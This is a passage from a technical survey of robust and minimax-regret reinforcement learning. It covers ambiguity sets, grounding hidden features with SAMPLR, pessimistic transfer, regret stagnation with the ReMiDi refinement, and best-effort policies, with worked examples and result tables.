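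The drawback is that the opponent can combine bad conditions that never occur together. Suppose the robot crosses ten rooms, exactly one of which has a wet floor. Always going fast guarantees a total of 99, and the robot can guarantee slightly more by using what it learns on the way. A rectangular opponent chooses each floor separately, so it can make all ten wet. The guaranteed totals are then 0 for going fast, 50 for steady and 80 for slow. The robust planner therefore goes slowly, giving up 19 points to guard against ten wet floors, which can't occur.

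Blanchet and colleagues attribute this pessimism to the opponent being able to act again at every moment. They also say that the size of the ambiguity set is hard to choose, because small changes in it greatly affect performance. In their own formulation, the opponent moves the prior only once, at the start. This makes the policy less pessimistic, but ordinary dynamic programming no longer works.

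The timing also determines whether the agent has any reason to learn. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish an opponent that fixes the parameters once from one that may choose again at each visit to a state. They consider the first more attractive statistically but too hard to solve. Against the second, what happened on the last visit doesn't help predict the next, so an adaptive policy has little benefit. In minimax-Bayes training, the environment stays the same throughout an episode, and most of what the agent does is learn about it.

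### What the opponent may choose, and when

| Approach | The opponent chooses | When |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Bayes | Any prior over environments | Once, before the episode |
| Γ-minimax | A prior from the set Γ | Once, before the episode |
| Conditional value at risk | A prior that gives no environment more than 1/α times its trusted probability | Once, before the episode |
| Robust decision process | Transition probabilities from an ambiguity set | Usually at every step |
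| Bayesian ambiguity set | Transition probabilities that the data leave plausible | Usually at every step |
| Distributionally robust decision process | A distribution over transition probabilities | Usually anew for each visit to a state |

Conditional value at risk is the average result in the worst share α of cases. It equals the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches zero. With α = 0.4, the opponent can again raise the share of wet floors from 10% to 25%. The steady robot then averages 8.75, compared with 8.25 for the fast one and 8 for the slow one. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) show in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures* that for some ambiguity sets, robust planning is the same as minimising a coherent risk measure, a family that includes conditional value at risk. In their game, nature reacts after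 each action, so the agent gains nothing by randomising.

Schnitzer and colleagues control a simpler quantity, the probability that a policy falls below a stated level of performance in a new environment. They bound this probability by testing the policy in sampled environments. Designers can discard the few worst samples to guarantee a higher level of performance, but the risk of falling below that level is then greater. Unlike conditional value at risk, this probability does not measure how bad the failures are.

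Bayesian ambiguity sets are built from recorded transitions. In an example from Petrik and Russell, ten recorded transitions lead to three possible next states in the proportions 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. By my calculation, a standard 90% confidence region lets the opponent move 52 percentage points of probability, enough to make any one of the three states impossible. A region built from a Bayesian posterior (the agent's belief after seeing the data) can be much smaller if the prior is informative. Petrik and Russell then shrink the set further, because a confidence region gives a reliable lower bound for every possible policy at once, and the designers need one only for the policy they will use.

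Distributionally robust decision processes are easy to confuse with minimax-Bayes, because in both the opponent picks a distribution over environments. Yu and Xu assume that the parameters of different states are independent and treat each visit as a visit to a new state. A policy's expected reward then depends only on the average transition probabilities, which reduces the problem to an ordinary robust one. Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*, shows that averaging fails when one environment is drawn at the start and kept. Suppose a door either always opens or never opens, with equal probability. Two pushes open it with probability 1/2, but with probability 3/4 in the averaged environment, where each push works with probability 1/2.

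### Hidden features with a known frequency

For some variables, the prior arguably should not move at all. If the designers have measured that 10% of floors are wet, a robot trained with 40% wet floors acts as if wet floors were four times as common as they are. Its average regret in use is 1.8, compared with 0.8 for the robot that goes fast.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, use the example of a self-driving car that can't see black ice, which is rare on the roads where it drives. Training that favours icy roads may produce a car that drives slowly in fair weather. Distorting the mix of training environments matters only for features that remain uncertain given what the agent has observed. If the car could see the ice, it could learn the right response to each kind of road, whatever the mix.

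The simplest correction, naive grounding, draws the hidden features at their true rate and lets the opponent choose everything else. This is in effect Γ-minimax with part of the prior fixed. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) studies a set of priors with the same structure, in which all priors have the same marginal distribution for one variable but can have any conditional distribution for a second variable given the first.

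Jiang and colleagues tested naive grounding in a game where the agent passes through up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and earns 3, while the banana is correct in the rest and earns 10. The agent can't tell which is correct, so it should always choose the banana, which earns an average of 3 instead of 2.1. Robust PLR, which replays high-regret levels, kept changing which fruit was usually correct, and its agents did worst. Agents trained on random levels averaged about 1 because they struggled to get through the rooms. Agents trained using replay with naive grounding did best.

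The poor result for robust PLR is probably due more to unstable training than to the minimax policy itself. An exact minimax-regret agent that always reached the last room would choose the banana 77% of the time and average 2.79, only 7% below the best possible.

Naive grounding has a drawback when rare events teach useful skills, because the agent then seldom practises on ice. Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, separates the situations the agent visits from the outcomes it learns from:

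1. The replay rule picks a track, perhaps a very icy one, and the agent drives on it.
2. At each step, a second simulator copies the exact state of the car. It redraws the hidden ice using the true frequencies and what the agent has experienced so far.
3. The agent's action runs in the second simulator, and the agent learns from the reward and next state there.
4. The agent continues on the original track.

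The agent therefore gets into unusual situations but learns how they turn out at realistic rates. Here are the average returns on Formula 1 circuits, over ten training runs:

| Ice on the test tracks | Random levels | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

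SAMPLR performed no worse in usual conditions and much better on very icy tracks. Under the assumed distribution, ice covers about 6% of the track on average, and the ice rate exceeds 40% in only about one of every 2,000 draws. Robust PLR gave its agents too little ice, the opposite of what the car example suggests. Jiang and colleagues think this is because regret grows with the achievable return, which is higher on clear tracks. An opponent's bias can therefore go in either direction, and the designers may not predict which.

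SAMPLR needs a simulator that can be reset to any state. It also needs the true frequencies, which were supplied exactly in the experiment. Like data-regularised generation, it helps designers who have information about where the agent will work. If nobody knows how often roads are icy, SAMPLR has no known rate to restore, and starting from a range of plausible rates better reflects what the designer knows.

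### Pessimism about a system nobody has tried

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, assume that the designers have several source environments and know a limit on how far the target's transition probabilities can be from those of each source. The trainer uses this limit to construct a lower bound f(π) on the utility V(π) of every policy in the target, and then picks the policy π_f with the highest bound. If π* is the best policy for the target, then

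V(π*) − V(π_f) ≤ V(π*) − f(π_f) ≤ V(π*) − f(π*).

The first step holds because f is a lower bound, and the second because π_f maximises f. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which f underestimates the best policy, so a tighter bound gives a better guarantee.

To get the bounds, Zhang and colleagues solve a robust decision process around each source. One version averages the pessimistic estimates from all the sources at every planning step. Another takes the highest, which is a valid lower bound because each estimate is one. In minimax-Bayes, by contrast, the agent prepares for the source that is worst for it. Taking the highest estimate stops a very different source from making the policy worse, although a source can also have a low estimate because it is difficult.

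In one test, a robot chose between searching for cans, which risks draining its battery, and waiting for someone to bring one. Searches succeeded 85% to 90% of the time in the seven source environments but only 10% of the time in the target. Ordinary transfer methods produced robots that searched and did badly, while the pessimistic robots waited. But the designers had allowed probabilities to shift by up to 0.8, just enough to cover the target. The test shows that the method works when the limit is right, but choosing the limit is the hard part. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that domain randomisation can do better when the limit is inaccurate. *Learning When to Stop* objects more broadly that robust methods make designers commit to an uncertainty set in advance, as if they already knew how the environment would change.

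Much recent work tries to learn the set from data. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) builds one for each state and action from recorded transitions, handling each coordinate of the state separately. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its sets from disagreement among several learned value functions. Other papers adjust the degree of pessimism. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) criticises the common practice of planning for one model chosen by rank, for example the second-worst of ten, because it ignores the other nine and allows only ten levels of caution. Its method combines the models and uses the data to choose the level of caution. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) removes the opponent and averages over the posterior,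 which is never more pessimistic than planning for the worst model the posterior allows.

Data can reduce uncertainty about the system that produced them, but much less about how a different system will behave. The method in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates its posterior during training, and in the long run the posterior converges to the training environment's true transition probabilities. Protection that comes only from this uncertainty therefore fades as the agent learns, even if the agent will be deployed in a different environment.

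Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find that learning the parameters removes a decision's sensitivity to errors in the posterior, but not to errors in the likelihood, the part of the model that specifies what each parameter value predicts. For example, a simulator has a likelihood error if none of its settings makes the floors as slippery as real wet floors.

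## When many policies share the best worst case

The minimax rule compares policies only by their worst results. If two policies have the same worst-case regret, the rule ranks them equally, even if one is much better in every other environment.

Suppose an agent trains on 102 environments. Two are corridors that look identical, where the agent must turn left or right without seeing the goal. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The other 100 are mazes that all look different, and a skilled agent can solve every one. Reaching the goal earns 1 and failing earns 0.

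An agent that goes left in the corridors with probability q has a regret of 1 − q in one and q in the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least 0.5, which it achieves by tossing a coin. Here are two policies that both toss a coin in the corridors:

| Policy | Regret in each corridor | Regret in each maze | Highest regret | Average return over all 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
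| Clumsy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Both policies are minimax. Against the clumsy agent, an opponent that splits its probability equally between the corridors causes an average regret of 0.5. If the opponent gave the mazes a share s, the average would fall to 0.5 − 0.1s, so it gains nothing by choosing them. The agent can't reduce its regret in the corridors either, so training has reached an exact solution of the game, and the agent gets no more practice in the mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this problem *regret stagnation*.

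The opponent chooses mazes early in training, when the agent's regret there is close to 1, but it gains nothing by choosing them once that regret falls below 0.5. In an example from Beukman and colleagues, the agent may learn nothing useful. Guessing the side of a hidden goal earns 1 or −1, so the regret is 1 on average. Solving an ordinary maze earns at most 0.9, so an agent that never solves one is still minimax. Maximin utility has a similar weakness, shown by the Prisoner's Dilemma policy that never learned to respond to a cooperator.

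### Irreducible regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the Bayesian regret of the Bayes-optimal policy the *irreducible regret* of the prior. It is 0.5 for an equal mixture of the two corridors and zero for any mixture of the mazes. It is also zero for a prior with only one corridor, since an agent trained there would learn which way to turn.

Environments can look alike without causing any irreducible regret. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, give an exact formula for a choice between two actions. Let δ be the cost of the first action minus the cost of the second, which depends on a state the agent can't see. Given what the agent has observed, the irreducible regret is

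½(average of |δ| − |average of δ|).

In the corridors, δ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the formula gives ½(1 − 0) = 0.5. If the same action were at least as good in both corridors, the two terms would be equal and the irreducible regret would be zero.

Meng and colleagues measured irreducible regret in a simulated system with a hidden orientation, where the penalty was the squared distance from a goal. They used two sets of 38,400 combinations of observations and goals. In half of the combinations, two orientations fitted the observations, but they required different actions in only 27% of these cases in one set and 30% in the other. Irreducible regret over all combinations averaged 0.33 and 0.40 respectively, and fell to zero when an extra rotation revealed the orientation. Giving an agent the missing observation, where possible, is probably better than any change to the training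 objective.

A poor estimate of regret can also cause stagnation. Monette and colleagues mention a level where returns range from 0 to 1 but the agent can't get above 0.7. A trainer who measures regret against a return of 1 will record at least 0.3, however well the agent does.

Beukman and colleagues keep ordinary regret as the opponent's score and add a rule for choosing among minimax policies. Subtracting the irreducible regret from that score would leave Bayes-optimal regret, which doesn't help in choosing a prior when the agent always responds perfectly.

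### Fixing the worst levels and playing again

Their refinement solves a series of games:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy and a worst-case prior for the full set of levels.
2. Remove every level that has positive probability under that prior.
3. Fix the agent's behaviour after every history of observations and actions that could occur when it follows its policy in the removed levels.
4. Solve the game again on the remaining levels, letting the agent change its behaviour only after other histories.
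5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no levels remain.

The result is a *Bayesian level-perfect* minimax-regret policy. In the example, the first game fixes the coin toss in the corridors. The second game contains only the mazes, so the opponent must choose among them, and the agent's regret there falls to zero.

The policy remains minimax throughout. Its regret in the removed levels can't change because its behaviour there is fixed. Its highest regret in the remaining levels can't rise because the agent could always keep its previous policy. Beukman and colleagues also prove that the policy is "Bayesian", meaning that after every history that can occur, the agent acts as if it were responding optimally to some belief about the levels, updated by Bayes' rule.

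Solving a new minimax problem after every observation can break the original guarantee. Suppose an agent bets $100 on which of two environments it is in, after seeing a signal that is right 99% of the time. Betting with the signal earns $98 on average, for a regret of $2 in each environment. If the agent solves a new minimax problem after seeing the signal, both environments are still possible, so it protects itself by tossing a coin, and its regret rises to $100. The refinement avoids this by never changing a decision that the agent might have to make in the worst levels.

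### ReMiDi in practice

The algorithm for this is called ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions. Beukman and colleagues built it on robust PLR, which trains only on replayed high-regret levels:

1. Run robust PLR for a fixed number of iterations, on the assumption that it gets close to equilibrium.
2. Keep the resulting buffer of levels and start a new, empty one.
3. For each new random level, try the agent's actions in the levels of the earlier buffers too. If the observations match those from an earlier level for the whole episode, reject the new level.
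4. Train on the levels in the new buffer, updating the policy only on the parts of each episode that the agent can distinguish from the earlier levels.
5. Start another buffer after the same number of iterations, up to a preset limit.

The first test had six one-step environments in three pairs, and the two environments in each pair looked identical. The lowest achievable worst-case regret was 1 in one pair and 0.175 in each of the other two. Ordinary minimax training soon sampled only the pair with the minimum of 1, and its regret in the other two stayed above their minimum. ReMiDi reached the minimum in all three pairs.

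The next test had 64 levers, one of them correct. In half of the random levels, the agent could see which lever was correct, and it earned 1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one. In the other half it had to guess, and the rewards were 10 and −10. Guessing has a regret of about 19.7, while ignoring a visible answer has a regret of at most 2. Robust PLR therefore trained almost entirely on levels that required guessing, and its agents failed even when they could see the answer. ReMiDi's agents chose perfectly when they could see the answer and did as well as robust PLR's when they couldn't, succeeding about 1 time in 64.

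In grid mazes, robust PLR trained agents almost exclusively on T-shaped mazes with hidden goals. These agents did poorly in ordinary mazes, while ReMiDi's did better. The same happened when the opponent could blank out the agent's entire view, although robust PLR's agents still solved many test mazes.

The last test involved four simulated robots. Some levels asked the robot to walk forward, and others asked it to guess an arbitrary action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. These are the average walking returns over ten runs:

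| Training method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Replay of low-return levels | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

These differences are large, but Beukman and colleagues deliberately built the tests to have high irreducible regret. They say stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well in every level and partly because trainers used imperfect estimates of regret. They expect stagnation to matter more as those estimates improve and environments become more complex.

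ReMiDi's full refinement may require as many games as there are levels, so the experiments stopped after two or four. In the mazes, each earlier buffer held 256 levels, so checking a new level against three buffers means running the agent's actions in up to 768 other levels. The experiments used a single network for all the games, so later training could still change behaviour that the theory treats as fixed.

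The method also requires a way to tell which histories are possible in which levels. Comparing observations works in deterministic environments, but random sensor noise could make every episode look new, and the hopeless levels would then enter the next buffer. Beukman and colleagues suggest learning a model that estimates how likely a history is in the earlier levels, and treating the history as new if that probability is low enough.

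### Best-effort policies

The clumsy policy has a simpler defect, in that the skilled one never does worse and often does better. One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Researchers in robust optimisation faced this problem earlier. *Adjustable robust treatment-length optimization in radiation therapy* (2019) credits Iancu and Trichakis with defining, in 2014, solutions that have the best worst case and that no other solution dominates. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) found in a facility-location problem that such solutions can do significantly better than others with the same worst case when the worst case doesn't happen.

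Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, apply the idea to robust decision processes, where the opponent chooses transition probabilities. They call a policy *best-effort* if no other policy dominates it, and *optimal robust best-effort* if it also has the highest possible worst-case return. They prove that such a policy always exists if the opponent's choices in different states are independent.

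In the paper's example, an agent starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach one that gives a reward of 1 per step. Action 1 succeeds with probability ξ and action 2 with probability 2ξ, where the opponent chooses ξ between 0 and 0.5. At ξ = 0 neither action works, so every policy has a worst-case return of zero. For any larger ξ, action 2 is better, so only the policy that always chooses it is best-effort. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ξ = 0.5, always choosing action 2 gives a return of 6.2, compared with 4.5 for action 1.

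The algorithm narrows the set of policies in stages:

1. Keep the policies with the highest worst-case return.
2. If several remain, keep those with the highest return under the most favourable transition probabilities.
3. If there is still a tie, choose an action in each state by how quickly the return rises as the probabilities move away from the worst case.
4. Break any further tie by how slowly the return falls as they move away from the best case.

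If stage 2 leaves a single policy, no other policy can dominate it. A dominating policy would have a worst case and a best case at least as good, so it would also have survived both stages.

Abate and colleagues tested the method in grids where an agent may slip and stay in place. For each direction, one action had a fixed slipping probability p, and another had an unknown probability of at most p. Both actions had the same worst case, but the second could never do worse than the first. PRISM, a standard tool for analysing decision processes, chose the second action in 21% to 90% of states, depending largely on the order in which the researchers listed the actions. Adding the best-case stage raised this to 100% in every test. The total time rose from about 2 seconds to 4 in the small grids, but by only about 11% in grids with 10,000 states. In a separate implementation, comparing rates of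 change also gave 100% and added less than 10% to the time.

These tests are a proof of concept, since the researchers built a tie into every direction of movement. They still show that an arbitrary implementation detail can determine whether an ordinary solver picks a policy that does better in other environments without worsening the worst case.

### Caution or optimism in breaking ties

After the first game, Beukman and colleagues still minimise the worst regret in what is left. Stage 2 of the algorithm by Abate and colleagues compares policies by their most favourable case instead. Suppose a small network can learn only two policies that toss a coin in the corridors. One has a regret of 0.1 in every maze, and the other has a regret of 0.4 in one maze and zero in the other 99. Neither dominates the other, so both are best-effort. The refined game selects the first policy, while the best-case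 rule selects the second because it can earn the full reward of 1. The second policy also does better on average over the mazes.

A Bayesian level-perfect policy isn't necessarily best-effort. For example, there could be a third environment that looks like the two corridors, and the agent could turn left either quickly or slowly. Speed makes no difference in the corridors. In the third environment, turning right or turning left slowly earns 1, but turning left quickly earns only 0.2. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between turning right and turning left quickly has a regret of 0.5 in each corridor and 0.4 in the third environment. Turning left slowly instead would reduce the regret in the third environment to zero without changing the other two. But the first game may commit the agent to the quick turn, and the agent never sees anything in the third environment that would let it change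 its behaviour.

The *leximin* rule avoids this by comparing the worst results first, then the second-worst, and so on, whether or not the environments look different. Beukman and colleagues suggest refining their method toward leximin. The rule can also be described in terms of priors. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) studies choices that are optimal against a ranked list of adversarial priors, where each prior is used only to break ties left by those above it. If the list covers every possible state and is adversarial enough, the choice satisfies leximin. For a finite set of options, the converse also holds.

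The best-effort definition seems the better minimum standard, because there is no good reason to accept a dominated policy. However, the algorithm of Abate and colleagues doesn't apply to minimax-Bayes training, because the agent faces one fixed environment throughout an episode, so conditions in different states aren't independent. ReMiDi is less complete but works with adaptive neural policies.

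Another way to get an undominated policy is to choose, among the worst-case optimal policies, one with the highest total return over the possible models, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows. When policies are judged by regret, this rule is the Hodges–Lehmann compromise with the cap set at the minimax regret and an equal trusted probability for every environment.

### Keeping every environment in training

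These rules apply only to exact ties, which are rare in practice. If the skilled agent's worst-case regret were 0.501 and the clumsy agent's were 0.5, each rule would still choose the clumsy one. Abate and colleagues plan to extend their method to policies whose worst case is close to the best.

A minimum sampling rate already allows a small sacrifice of this kind. It is the earlier mixture of a trusted prior and a free opponent, with a uniform prior as the trusted one. If ε is the uniform prior's share of the episodes, the agent minimises ε times its average regret plus (1 − ε) times its highest regret. For any ε above zero, the skilled policy is then strictly better than the clumsy one. The worst case also gets only slightly worse. If V is the minimax regret, the minimax policy scores at most V on this objective, so the best policy does too, and the best policy's highest regret is at most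 V/(1 − ε). Reserving 5% of the episodes, as Villin and colleagues did in their cooking experiments, raises this bound from 0.5 to 0.526.

The weakness is that each maze gets very little training. With ε = 5%, a regret of 0.4 in one maze adds only 0.0002 to the objective, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best value could leave that much regret in each of five mazes. Ordinary training has the same difficulty with rare environments.

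An entropy term shifts more training to the mazes when the agent does badly there. With the entropy weight α, the opponent's best response gives each environment a probability proportional to e^(regret/α). If α is 0.03, close to the value Monette and colleagues used in their mazes, the 100 mazes receive these shares:

| Regret in each maze | Share of training in the mazes |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% |
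| 0.3 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% |

The clumsy agent would therefore get a lot of practice at first, but almost none once its regret fell to 0.2. An exact solution would still have zero regret in the mazes, because every maze keeps some probability, but training could take a very long time to reach it. With the entropy term, the worst-case regret can also exceed the minimum by up to α ln n, which is 0.14 here. Beukman and colleagues accept that stronger entropy regularisation could help, but point out that the opponent would still sample inefficiently whenever high regret doesn't mean the agent can learn.

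The ReMiDi experiments compared it with two replay methods that never train on unselected random levels. Half of the random levels in the maze tests were ordinary mazes, so uniform training, or replay with a reserved share of random levels, might have removed much of the problem. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much ReMiDi's added complexity helps. Reserving a share of training for random levels seems sensible to try first, with ReMiDi as an option if the useful levels are too rare for that to work.

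Changing the score is less reliable. The filter that Mead and colleagues use removes levels the agent has never solved, but it would keep the corridors, because an agent that tosses a coin solves each one half the time. That success rate also gives the corridors the highest possible learnability score. Li, Li and Varakantham argue that regret measures only the most an agent could learn from a level, and they propose scoring levels by how much the agent actually improves. This would stop the corridors from dominating training once the agent had learned to toss a coin. But nothing would then keep the agent tossing it, and if later training in the mazes made it always turn left, its worst-case regret would rise from 0.5 to 1.
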